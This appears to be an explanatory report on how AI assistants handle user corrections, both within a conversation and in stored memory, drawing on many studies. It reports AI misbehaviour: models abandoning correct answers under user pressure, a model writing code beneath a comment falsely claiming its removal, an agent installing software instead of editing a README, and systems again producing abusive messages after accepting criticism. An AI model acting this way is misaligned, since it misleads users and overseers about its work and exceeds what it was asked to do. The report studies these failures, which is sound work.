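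If they repeated the test many times with new tasks of the same kind, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true uptake. The formula treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. Because both sets use the same 40 tasks, analyzing the answers in pairs would usually give a slightly narrower interval. Running each of the 40 tasks five times would not be equivalent to running 200 different tasks, because a task that is easy once is probably easy every time. Cahyono handled this by averaging the answers for each task before comparing conditions.

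The correction clearly had an effect, since even the low end of the interval is 25 points. But if Priya's standard for reliability was a 90% success rate, the correction fell short at 75%, and the interval of roughly 62% to 88% suggests that bad luck isn't the reason. The spillover is also a problem. Its size is uncertain, since the low end of its interval is only about 5 points, but Priya would be unwise to ignore it.

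Now suppose that two weeks later only 22 of the 40 dinner requests get a meat dish, a drop from 75% to 55%. The correction may be wearing off, but the drop could also be due to chance, because its 95% interval runs from about zero to 40 points. With 100 tasks each time, the same drop would have an interval of about 7 to 33 points. Forty tasks are enough to detect a large uptake but too few to track a gradual decline.

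### What one anecdote can establish

Most users will test a correction only once. Under the invented numbers, a good answer has a 75% chance of appearing if the correction worked and a 30% chance if it did nothing. One good answer should therefore raise an undecided user's confidence that the correction worked from 50% to only about 71%. Three good answers out of three, on different tasks in fresh sessions, would raise that confidence to about 94%. For a low-stakes preference, three tries may be enough.

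A single bad answer can disprove a strong claim, such as that corrections always work. If a user corrects an assistant about her nut allergy and it still suggests a peanut satay sauce, that shows a correction can fail, no matter how many good answers the assistant also gives. Ellis's single trial with Gemini is evidence of the same kind.

A run of answers without errors is weaker evidence that a correction worked than it seems. If an assistant suggests 40 recipes without nuts after a user corrects it, its true failure rate could still be about 7%. A single answer, good or bad, also can't show that the correction caused it, because the assistant might have given the same answer without the correction.

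### Separating undershoot from side effects

Counting faults treats each answer as good or bad, but an answer can also move in the right direction by the wrong amount, or include changes that nobody requested. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured these errors separately in rewriting tasks, where a user might ask for a text that is harder to read and a little longer.

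They scored each text on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, using fixed formulas, and put each score on a scale from 0 to 1. A text is then a point in a four-dimensional space. The request is an arrow from the original text to a target, and the rewrite lands somewhere else. The distance between the rewrite and the target is the steering error, which splits into two parts:

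$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\text{error along the requested direction}}{\text{distance requested}}$$

$$\text{orthogonality} = \frac{\text{error at right angles to that direction}}{\text{distance actually moved}}$$

Miscalibration and orthogonality are both zero for a perfect rewrite. Suppose a text scores 0.3 for reading difficulty and 0.3 for formality, and the user wants its difficulty raised to 0.7 with no change in formality. The model returns a text that scores 0.6 on both. Difficulty rose by 0.3, which is 0.1 short of the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Formality also rose by 0.3, which the user didn't want. The straight-line distance between the old and new scores is 0.42, so orthogonality is 0.3/0.42, or about 0.71.

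The main test paired each of 64 texts from news sites, Reddit, novels and television synopses with 32 goals, making 2,048 requests. Each goal changed three of the four properties and kept the fourth fixed. Chang and colleagues drew goals evenly from the whole range because ordinary chat logs contain many requests for "longer and more formal" text but few for "shorter and more formal" text. The prompts used "slightly" and "much" for small and large changes, and included an instruction to leave everything else alone. The scoring grouped changes into matching bands so that models would not lose points because "slightly" and "much" are vague.

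The side effects were large even for Llama 3.3 70B, the best model on this measure. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, close to that of the made-up rewrite above. Its median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking levels at random. Larger models were better at judging how far to go, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion one. Size did little to reduce side effects. The GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models showed a similar pattern.

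Part of the explanation seems to be that the models change some properties together. When asked for harder text with no mention of formality, Llama 3.3 tended to make the text more formal as well. The median error was 0.535 for requests to move the two properties in opposite directions, such as harder but less formal, and 0.404 for requests to move them in the same direction. These prompts explicitly ruled out other changes, so the added formality counts as an error here, even though many real users who want harder text wouldn't mind it.

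Rewording the prompt helped little. On the small Llama 3.1 model, Chang and colleagues tried giving specific editing instructions, asking the model to explain its planned edits first, and removing the instruction to change nothing else. The best combination cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects remained severe, probably because the model could produce good rewrites but rarely did. When the researchers generated several rewrites and kept the one closest to the target, four attempts were enough for the small model to beat a single attempt by any of the models, including GPT-4.1. Each further doubling of attempts cut the median error by at most 0.031. The method also requires a way to measure how far each rewrite is from the target, which a user correcting her assistant doesn't have.

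Further training did more, reducing the small model's mean steering error from 0.300 to 0.119 in a simpler test with only difficulty and formality. Mean orthogonality changed little, from 0.147 to 0.160, but the earlier figure looked better than it should have because the untrained model had copied the original text word for word in 13.2% of cases, and a copy has no side effects. Anyone testing a correction should watch for this, because an assistant that ignores the correction will get an excellent score for spillover. The trained model stopped copying but used odd shortcuts. It made one news story less formal by adding phrases like "totally getting roasted", which lengthened the sentences so much that the reading level rose from grade 9.9 to grade 12.6.

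The study covers single requests, not stored corrections, and its newest models date from 2025. Current models may well do better, but the closest later work doesn't settle this because it reports no figure comparable to 0.718. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measures how strongly a steering method produces a chosen concept and any damage it does to fluency, general ability and safety. *RealControlBench* (2026) tests three models on tasks such as following instructions and using tools. It found that ordinary prompting remains hard to beat and that gains in the target behavior can come with losses in accuracy, so side effects evidently persist.

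### What current tests leave out

Much of the evidence on memory comes from simulated users, which are language models instructed to play a person. Li and colleagues based their four simulated users on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, with the names changed. Simulation lets researchers repeat months of conversation under controlled conditions, but it also removes much of what makes correcting an assistant difficult.

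Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people do 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 user simulators. On a 100-point index of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not necessarily better simulators. The simulated users were too cooperative and gave complete information too early. When the assistant made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly where people would push back. This is a serious weakness for research on corrections, since pushing back is the behavior being studied.

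*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated users overestimated an assistant's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones, so readers can't correct for the error by simply discounting the results. Changing the model that played the user moved success rates by up to 9 percentage points. Simulation was also less accurate for some groups, particularly speakers of African American and Indian English. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports that prompted simulators have trouble sticking to the goals and profiles they receive. If a simulated user doesn't stick to its assigned preference, it is a poor test of whether the assistant remembers that preference.

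Language models usually do the scoring as well. Cahyono's two judges agreed on 82% of the items they checked, which is decent but leaves room for error when the effect is small. As a safeguard, he counted an item as missing only if both judges said so. Feng and colleagues report closer agreement, both between models and among human raters. In the study by Li and colleagues, the same model played the user and judged the assistant, so the match between the two sets of ratings is weaker evidence that the judge is accurate, although a second model rechecked a sample. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated assistants higher overall than people did, by 18% of the scale. Some corrections don't need a model judge, because a short script can count words and anyone can see whether a recipe contains chicken.

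The tests also cover little real time. Li and colleagues' users went through 99 sessions covering four months of their lives, but each session took 10 to 20 minutes to run, and the underlying model stayed the same throughout. Feng and colleagues fed in a history and tested immediately afterward. These designs can show whether an assistant still follows a preference after receiving a lot of other information, but not whether it would after the underlying model is replaced.

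The largest gap in testing is that researchers mostly study memory systems they can install and inspect, while ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep theirs on company servers. Querying a commercial model directly, without a user's account, is a poor guide to what users see. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same 13 prompts into their own accounts. When the prompt asked for company recommendations, direct queries produced Tesla 93% of the time and users' accounts 35%. Personalization may not account for the whole difference, because a chat product also adds its own instructions to the model.

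Wang and colleagues want companies to give researchers anonymized or synthetic user profiles and to explain how personalization works. Until then, outside auditors can recruit volunteers to run matched tasks in their own accounts before and after a correction. Only the companies can copy a real user's memory, change one line and run both versions on the same day.

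## Correcting the assistant within a conversation

A correction is easiest to follow right after the user types it, because it is still in the context window and the software doesn't have to extract, store, merge or retrieve anything. Even then, models often fail to follow it, and how often depends heavily on what the correction contains.

### Ten rounds of good feedback

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models about as much help as they could without revealing the answer. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, two Llama 4 models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, all released between December 2024 and April 2025. Whenever a model got a question wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake, using the correct answer and, for some tasks, a worked solution. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the explanation. The model then tried again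 with all its earlier attempts and the explanations in view, for up to ten rounds.

Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared this accuracy with a target, the accuracy of an ideal model that fully used the feedback. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, even the best models finished 15% to 25% below the target. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the gap was 3% to 8%. AIME has only 30 problems, so its figures are rough, but models fell short on all nine tasks.

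Poor feedback explains only a minority of the failures. Of the problems that Claude 3.7 still got wrong after ten rounds, between 63% and 100%, depending on the task and version, were cases where the model didn't use clear, accurate feedback. Another model classified the failures, and human checkers agreed with it on 96% of a sample.

Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations and found no support for them:

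- **Overconfidence.** The probability that a model assigned to the words of its first answer didn't predict whether it would eventually get the question right.
- **Familiar subjects.** Models were no more stubborn about people and places with many Wikipedia page views.
- **Long chains of reasoning.** Problems that needed more steps were not noticeably harder to correct.
- **A few impossible questions.** Different models got stuck on different questions.

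Repetition seems to be part of the problem. On multiple-choice questions, models often went back to the same one or two options after being told they were wrong, when eliminating the rejected options would have worked better. The researchers tried generating 25 answers at a time and discarding any that the model had already given. This raised accuracy, but not to the target.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) suggests one reason for the repetition. In tests of six small models that act by writing commands, every model became more likely to repeat a failed command once the command and its error message were in the transcript. The models' most likely output was an exact copy of the failed command on 19% of the test items, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from the presence of the command, not from the error message. If wrong answers have the same effect, each failed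 attempt left in a conversation makes the next one slightly more likely to fail.

Newer models had some of the same trouble. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tested GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models on hard reasoning tasks, with several turns of feedback from a teacher, and all four still left many problems unsolved. These models are also outdated now, so their scores are a poor guide to how a current assistant would do.

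### Large gains that still fall short

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, found much more encouraging results. They collected 1,000 examples of users objecting to a chatbot's answer in real conversations and asked two models to improve each answer, with and without the user's objection. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 70% of the time without the objection and 89% with it. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 26% and 53%.

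Both results can be true because the studies made different comparisons. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared feedback with no feedback, which is what uptake measures, and found gains of 19 and 27 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues compared the final success rate with the rate the feedback should have made possible. Their models also improved a great deal, and Qwen3-8B still failed on almost half the real objections. The tasks also differed. Jiang and colleagues hid the answer and kept returning to problems a model had already failed, while a user's objection can contain the fix.

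The figures from real conversations are approximate. They rely on a model's labels of whether each revision fixed the problem, and those labels agreed only weakly with a human checker's (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also removed feedback that reflected one person's taste, such as a user asking for a pasta recipe and then saying that it should be vegan. Personalized assistants get this kind of correction most, so the study is better evidence about errors than about preferences.

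In a cleaner test, the researchers planted errors in good answers to technical questions and varied how much the feedback revealed. Agreement between the judge and human checkers was much higher in this test (kappa = 0.81).

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash fixed the error | Qwen3-8B fixed the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
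| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems with detailed explanations, 26.7 percentage points more than when the only feedback was "The answer is wrong!"

### "Try again" or the right answer

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the user's objection from the alternative answer that usually accompanies it in a correction. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 200 trivia questions and got 81 wrong. Tran then replayed the same conversations with different follow-up messages.

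| The user's follow-up | Wrong answers fixed (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Says the answer was correct | 2 | 8 |
| Says it was wrong, offers nothing | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Says it was wrong, states the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Says it was wrong, states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

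(Most of the 15 losses after Tran objected and gave the right answer were scoring errors.)

The model corrected most of the 81 wrong answers only when the user supplied the right ones. It adopted the user's answer for 75% to 95% of the questions, depending on the wording, and "I think it's..." worked about as well as a flat statement. Asking again until the fifth turn fixed two of the wrong answers, and starting a new chat fixed none. Letting the model abstain also fixed none. It stopped the model from giving most of the wrong answers, but the model also abstained on 62% of the questions it had been getting right. Tran repeated the test on four models, with the rules set in advance, and every message that left out the answer fixed fewer than 15% of the errors.

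Tran's result is encouraging for corrections about the user, because users normally know the right answer about themselves. A user who says "I eat meat now" tells the assistant both that its assumption was wrong and what to replace it with. The result matters less for trivia, since repeating an answer it has just received is not very impressive for a model, and a user who already knows the answer has little need of an assistant. Tran's models were small and the answers short, so the exact rates may not carry over to tasks like planning dinner.

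The evidence is much less encouraging for claims about the world. The model gave up 77 of its 119 right answers when the user stated a wrong one, so whether a correction was true had little effect on whether the model accepted it. Objecting without offering another answer was nearly as damaging. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) found that objections also led a chemistry model to change its answers whether or not they were wrong. When told its answers were wrong, the model abandoned 22% to 32% of the correct ones and fixed only about 6% of the incorrect ones.

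"No, that's wrong" is a poor correction because it doesn't tell the model what to change. In a better one, the user states what she wants instead and where it applies: "I eat meat now, so include a chicken dish when I ask about my own dinners, but keep Priya's menu vegetarian." If she doubts a factual answer but doesn't know the right one, she can give the assistant a source. Tran found that inserting a sentence from a reference document repaired 67% to 76% of the stubborn errors if the sentence contained the answer, but at most 12% if it didn't. An unhelpful sentence also made 22% to 70% of the previously correct answers wrong, depending on the model.

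Adding detail to a correction doesn't always help. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of planning puzzles, found that GPT-5-Thinking had its highest success rate, 68%, when the feedback included suggestions. With a different style of prompt, its performance fell steadily as the feedback became more informative. Saying what the assistant should do instead is more important than explaining at length what went wrong.

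### Taking an instruction back

Some corrections cancel an earlier instruction. Suppose a user asks for a tofu option in every menu and later writes "forget the tofu". Both messages remain in the context window, and the model has to infer that only the later one applies.

Zhu (2026), in *Dead Text or Binding Clause?*, measured how often models relapse, his term for continuing to obey a cancelled instruction. The tests used 67 small programming tasks. In each scripted conversation, the user asked for several extra, empty functions and then withdrew one of those requests. The model then wrote the program, and a script checked whether it contained the unwanted function, ignoring comments that only mentioned it. Sometimes the model wrote the function directly beneath a comment claiming to have removed it, which is another reason not to rely on an assistant's own account of a correction.

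For Qwen3-8B, relapse depended on how many instructions the model had to keep track of. When unrelated messages came between the request and its withdrawal, the relapse rate was 1.1% with two extra functions, 23.8% with five and 40.3% with eight. The rate was already high immediately after the withdrawal and didn't grow as the conversation went on. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, had no relapses in about 600 runs each, so current assistants are unlikely to fail this test. But the test is simple. The model wrote only one program per conversation, so it had no earlier code of its own to copy the function from. In an ordinary coding session, it would.

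Zhu then compared three ways of preventing relapse in Qwen3-8B, with 402 runs of each and the same limits on tokens and attempts:

| What the software did | Relapse rate |
|---|---|
| Checked the program and asked for another try if it found a fault, but had no record of the withdrawal | 25% |
| Kept a record of which instructions still applied, and reported the unwanted function so that the model could try again | 2.5% |
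| Used that record to write one clean list of current instructions before the model began | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the checker information about the withdrawal. Without it, the checker had no basis for flagging the extra function. The clean list removed the remaining relapses but used about 400 more tokens per task. It also made unreadable output more common. In a related comparison, 6% of the programs written from such a list were in a form the checker couldn't read, compared with 0.2% of those written from the ordinary conversation.

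Users don't have such software, but a reminder can provide some of the same benefit. In that related comparison, the relapse rate was 13.5% with no reminder and 14.0% with an irrelevant note of similar length. It fell to 8.7% with a one-sentence reminder that the instruction no longer applied, and to 4.7% with a one-sentence replacement instruction. So "use beans instead of tofu" is probably safer than "forget the tofu". After several changes of mind, it seems sensible to write out everything that still applies in one message, as a manual version of Zhu's list. These findings concern instructions within one conversation, which are easier to cancel than a claim the assistant has already stored.

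### How programmers push back

Real users correct assistants constantly, at least when they are programming. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers of public software worked with coding agents, which are assistants that can edit files and run commands. The developers had agreed to share their logs. A model sorted more than 200,000 messages into ordinary requests and three kinds of pushback:

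- A *correction* supplies something the agent missed or changes its direction, as in "actually the API uses POST not GET".
- A *rejection* refuses or reverses the work, as in "undo that".
- A *failure report* tells the agent that the result doesn't work, as in "I get a 404 now".

In sessions with Claude Code, about 46% of users' messages were pushback, and users interrupted the agent in another 4.5% of turns, for a total of about half. This rate hardly differed between sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and sessions where the human did. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so it was mostly up to users to notice misunderstandings.

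Half is probably too high an estimate of how often the agent made a mistake. The "correction" category includes messages from users who changed their minds, such as "actually, let's do X instead". The model that sorted the messages also matched human labels on only 79% of a test sample when classifying whether a message was pushback. The developers were early adopters of a new logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions came from the toolmaker's own project.

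Despite frequent pushback, another model rated 87.5% of the sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success, though sessions whose work the user abandoned entirely may be missing from the data. For many users, correcting the agent seems to be a normal part of the work, but the corrections don't always succeed. In one of the worst-rated sessions, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite repeated corrections. In another session, a user asked for an edit to a README file and the agent started installing software instead. The user interrupted and sent the same request again, word for word.

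### The same request in a new session

Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, tested whether a correction carries over to a fresh session, using requests that an assistant should refuse. They sent each of six AI systems 1,600 requests for messages justifying digital abuse, such as a man's explanation to his wife of why he was tracking her location. Four systems, including Gemini 3 Flash, refused fewer than 1% of the requests. ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1% and wrongly fulfilled the other 142, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6% and wrongly fulfilled the other 54.

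The researchers then replied in the same conversation that the message was harmful, citing a European Union directive on violence against women. The systems acknowledged the harm and accepted the criticism every time. The researchers sent the original requests again in new sessions, on the same day and a week later.

| System | Requests wrongly fulfilled at first | Fulfilled again the same day | Fulfilled again after a week |
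|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 | 52 (96.3%) | 54 (100%) |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 142 | 137 (96.5%) | 140 (98.6%) |

This outcome was likely because the researchers sent each request through the companies' programming interfaces as an independent session, with no history or memory. The criticism and any apology that followed changed only the old conversation's context window, not the model's weights. The new session's context window held only the original request, so the model received the same text as before and mostly wrote the same kind of answer.

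All six systems could refuse these requests, and they almost always did when the researchers put a short preamble about the directive before the request. People who want such a message are unlikely to add that preamble themselves, so Lyu and colleagues want the companies to supply it. A user with an ordinary preference is happy to supply the text but doesn't want to type it at the start of every conversation. A memory feature can add it for her, provided that it stored the correction.

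## Correcting what the assistant has stored

Users have less say in what an assistant stores than they might expect. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved and, for 96% of them, found no sign that the user had asked it to save anything.

### Who writes the notes

The data came from 80 people who requested copies of their ChatGPT histories, as European data protection law allows, and donated them for research. Each copy showed when ChatGPT had sent text to its memory tool and what the user had written just before. Dash and colleagues searched those messages for phrases such as "remember", "add to memory" and "forget", and found such a phrase in only 84 cases. Fifteen people had no stored memories, and 25 had made at least one request.

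The search probably missed some requests. "From now on, call me Sam" contains none of the listed phrases, and the phrases are in English, while most participants lived in Europe. But even if the search missed two requests for every one it found, ChatGPT would still have saved 88% of the memories unprompted.

The sample is a bigger limitation. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. All had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of use, and 58 were men. People with embarrassing chats may have been less willing to donate them. The audit also covers only individual saved memories, not the background summary that ChatGPT now relies on.

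Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the ChatGPT memories were directly grounded in what the user had said. The other 16% come to about five memories for each person who had any. Some of those may still be true, but a user would have trouble tracing them to a remark she could correct. The model that classified the memories labeled 52% of them as describing the user's psychology, such as her feelings, wishes or beliefs. One recorded a fear of failure in major career decisions. A user who never asked for such a note may not know there is anything to correct.

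### What extraction leaves out

A note can accurately record what a user said and still mislead, because it may leave out the reply that showed she was wrong. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson et al., 2026) tested this with simulated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception about science, medicine or morality. A model then answered a related multiple-choice question, given either the whole conversation or only the notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. The researchers counted how often the model switched from the right answer it had given without any context to the wrong answer that the user's view favored.

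The models switched much more often with the notes than with the conversations the notes came from. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the full conversation and 41.2% with notes from Mem0, a widely used memory system. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2%. The effect was far smaller on science and medical questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%, depending on the memory system.

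Bensal and colleagues also varied how the conversation went. These are the rates for moral questions:

| What happened in the conversation | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant supported the user | 15.5% | 43.7% | 43.7% | 24.8% |
| The assistant pushed back, and the user did not give way | 5.3% | 42.1% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| The assistant pushed back, and the user admitted the mistake | 0.9% | 6.9% | 5.8% | 6.3% |

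With Mem0, the assistant's objections made almost no difference, because Mem0 mainly extracts what the user says. The objections helped with Zep, which keeps more of what the assistant says. All three systems responded strongly when the user retracted the claim herself. A user who changes her mind is therefore better off saying so in her own words before the conversation ends than relying on the system to store the assistant's explanation.

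Bensal and colleagues tried three fixes on Mem0, whose rate on the moral questions was initially 41.0%. A warning that memories might contain opinions or misconceptions lowered the rate to 26.5%. Having Mem0 extract from the assistant's messages as well as the user's lowered it to 20.3%, but Mem0 then tended to record the assistant's correction as something the user believed, alongside the misconception. Replacing the notes with a prose summary of both sides, at roughly the same length, lowered the rate to 12.8%. The summary also did slightly better than Mem0 on a separate test of recall, but it had no way to reconcile new information with old summaries, so it would probably get worse as conversations accumulated.

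The conversations were synthetic, and human raters found the moral ones somewhat less realistic than real chats. The comparison between the full conversation and the notes is still fair because both came from the same text.

### When the old note survives the new one

After extraction, the software has to fit the new note in with the old ones. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied how this goes wrong by logging every operation that created, changed or used a memory in four systems. Human annotators then traced 160 failures to the earliest operation that caused each one. As an illustration, the paper describes a system that stores a preference correctly and later overwrites it with a faulty update. The user would notice only when an answer went wrong, perhaps many conversations later. The paper does not report how often this happens.

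They also found that Mem0 sometimes changed the date of a memory without changing its content. That could easily undo a correction. If "User is vegetarian" gets a new date, a system that relies on the most recent memory may use it instead of the correction, "User eats meat now".

Finding the faulty step is hard even with complete logs. The best automatic method that Deng and colleagues tested identified it in 46% of cases. Users of commercial assistants have no such logs, so they can see that a correction failed but usually not why. The study found no errors in deletion, but this is weak evidence that deletion works. Only Mem0 supported deletion, deletions made up about 1% of its memory changes, and current benchmarks rarely test them.

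A system that settles conflicts by keeping the most recent statement can keep the wrong one. Suppose a user tells her assistant in June that she has moved from York to Leeds, then in July mentions a restaurant she liked "when I lived in York". The system could record that she lives in York again. *TrackMem* (Cheung, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out this weakness in Mem0 and O-Mem, which order facts by when people discussed them and not by when the events happened. Zep has a different weakness. It retires an old fact only if a model judges that the new one contradicts it, so if the model misses the conflict, both stay.

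Cheung and colleagues tested these systems on 15 invented conversations about investments, each spread over 6 to 20 months. They asked 64 questions about the current value of a figure that a speaker had revised, such as a price target. The same model answered from each system's notes. It scored 40.6% with notes from Zep, 54.0% with Mem0, and 73.4% with MemGPT, the best of the existing systems. With notes from TrackMem, the researchers' own system, it scored 86.5%. Given the entire transcript, the model scored 82.0%, so it sometimes chose an outdated figure even when it had every correction.

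In another comparison, the researchers retrieved the 27 messages most similar to each question. This method found about as much of the relevant evidence as TrackMem but scored 16.3 points lower on revised figures. The right message was usually among the 27, but nothing marked it as the current one.

TrackMem distinguishes a commitment, such as a price target, from an observation, such as a market price on a given day. A new commitment replaces the old one, while observations accumulate. When TrackMem cannot determine whether a new figure revises an old one, it keeps both, because Cheung and colleagues consider a duplicate less harmful than losing a valid figure. That is reasonable for bookkeeping, but when a user corrects a value, keeping both can leave the old one in use, which is the problem she was trying to fix.

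These scores come from the developers of a commercial product, and the same model wrote the conversations and graded the answers. The problems they report from real use are more persuasive, since they had little reason to invent them. TrackMem has run in an investment assistant since July 2026. Early on, it recorded figures from the assistant's replies as the user's own commitments. It also stored general rules, such as "no leverage", separately under each company the user discussed, so when a user changed a rule, only some of the copies were updated. The developers now store such rules once. New messages still take a median of 19 minutes to reach the memory, so a user who corrects the assistant and immediately tests it in a new chat may get the old answer.

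### Errors that return when a summary is rewritten

A memory summary creates another risk because the system keeps rewriting it. Each version draws on the one before, so a mistake can carry over, and a correction in one version may be missing from the next.

*KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2026) documented both problems in an agent playing a text game. The agent, which ran on a small language model, updated a written summary after each action. One summary placed the agent in the bathroom and said a metal pot held an unknown substance. The game then reported that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. In its next summary, the agent corrected the location but kept the mistake about the pot. A later summary got the location wrong again, although the agent had not left the kitchen. The agent kept the claim about the pot through several more reports that it was empty, then made the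 claim vague, and finally dropped it without ever recording that the pot was empty.

This is one episode, which the researchers picked out afterward, and it involved no user corrections. It shows that a corrected error can return, but not how often. Current assistants use much stronger models and may well do better. But the mechanism is close enough to a background summary that it makes sense for a user to check an important correction more than once. The pot example is another reason not to treat a missing line as proof that a correction worked, since a rewrite can drop a claim without correcting it.

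### A conclusion without its source

Some notes are hard to correct because they contain a conclusion without the facts behind it. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, tested this with short arithmetic problems. In one, a user buys 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each, for a total of $46. Kwon planted a false statement that the pens cost $27 altogether, so the model calculated a total of $55. A new session then received a note about the problem and a correction like "the pens subtotal is wrong, recheck that".

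If the note kept the quantities and prices but left out the wrong total, the two main models found the right total at least 99% of the time. If it also kept the wrong total and the false pens figure, Grok 4.3 still always succeeded, but Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, did so only 61% to 85% of the time. If the note contained only the wrong total, neither model ever recovered the right one, even with filler to make the note longer, which isn't surprising, since a bill can't be recalculated without knowing what was on it. Kwon also found that both models always declined to answer when the note was empty, but with only the wrong total in the note, Llama gave a wrong answer 17% of the time and Grok did so 57% of the time. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic declined in both cases when allowed to, but when the software required a number, they repeated the wrong total in 72% to 100% of trials.

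Ordinary memory software produced notes with the same defect, though not always. Using summaries from a tool made by the software company LangChain, Llama recovered the right total 38% of the time when Llama wrote the summary and 88% of the time when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Having a better model write the notes didn't fix the problem with Mem0, which made the original prices hard to find among figures of its own.

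Supplying the right total worked every time for Llama and Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted it in only 22% of trials and declined to answer in the rest, perhaps because it could not check the number.

Corrections such as "I eat meat now" avoid this problem because they supply the new value. The risk is greater for conclusions that an assistant has drawn from many remarks. Suppose a summary contains "User is on a tight budget" because the user planned several cheap trips as a student. If the summary also included that reason, she could say that she has graduated and the assistant could reconsider. If it included only the conclusion, she would have to notice it, work out what it affects and say what should replace it. Kwon's puzzles are much more clearly defined than real finances, so his percentages don't apply here, but keeping the reason next to the conclusion seems like good practice, at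 least with a capable model.

### What a saved claim does to later answers

The benchmark by Mao and colleagues tracks whether an agent saves a user's claim in its notes and then uses it to answer questions in a new session. Each of its 1,600 tasks starts with a five-turn chat in which the user makes a questionable claim. The software then wipes the conversation and opens a new session with three neutral questions, so the claim can reach that session only through the agent's notes. In one task, the user insists that decluttering is destructive and that people should catalog and keep everything, a practice called "Sentimental Archiving". In the new session, the user requests a guide for clients with cluttered rooms. An agent that had saved the idea told the client to catalog every item.

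The tasks use 100 claims, each worded in four styles and spread over the chat in four ways. Mao and colleagues ran them on 16 models in two open-source agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, and got more than 50,000 usable runs. Another model judged whether the later answers sided with the claim, used it in their reasoning, treated it as fact or stretched it beyond its original scope. A run failed a measure if any of its three answers failed it. The failure rate is the average over the four measures.

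The failure rate was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not. The lower figure is high because agents often favored the user's view even with no record of it. Part of the gap may exist because an agent that finds a claim convincing might be more likely both to save it and to repeat it. Comparing runs of the same task reduces the gap from 32.5 percentage points to 28.4, and comparing runs with the same model and framework reduces it to 25.3. The gap is still large, and it appeared in all 32 combinations of model and framework.

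Agents also changed claims while storing them. In 38.8% of runs, the stored version gave the claim more authority than the user had, which Mao and colleagues call status promotion. For example, an agent might store a passing opinion as a lasting preference, a fact or a procedure. In 25.0% of runs, the stored version no longer showed that the claim came from the user. One user described bankruptcy as a strategic "reset button", and an OpenClaw agent stored this as part of the user's business background and philosophy. Such a note is harder to correct than "User said in March that bankruptcy can be a good strategy", because neither the user nor the assistant can see that it began as a remark.

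Saved claims also affected answers on unrelated subjects. Eighteen of the 100 claims were paired with questions from another area of life. For instance, one user blamed personal problems on capitalism and later wanted help with a journal entry about not being able to start painting. On these tasks, the failure rate was 43.4% with a saved claim and 17.8% without one. Correcting a bad note may therefore improve answers on subjects where the user never noticed its influence.

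How the user worded a claim strongly affected whether the agent saved it. Hermes-Agent saved 74% of claims that read like a note about the user, but only 23% of those that sounded like opinions. OpenClaw saved 77% of claims worded as procedures and 7% of those worded as opinions. Spreading a claim over several turns barely changed how often either agent saved it. These were dubious claims, not corrections, but the agents presumably filter both the same way. "For future meal plans, include meat" should therefore be more likely to be saved than "I've been enjoying chicken lately", and mentioning the chicken again may not help.

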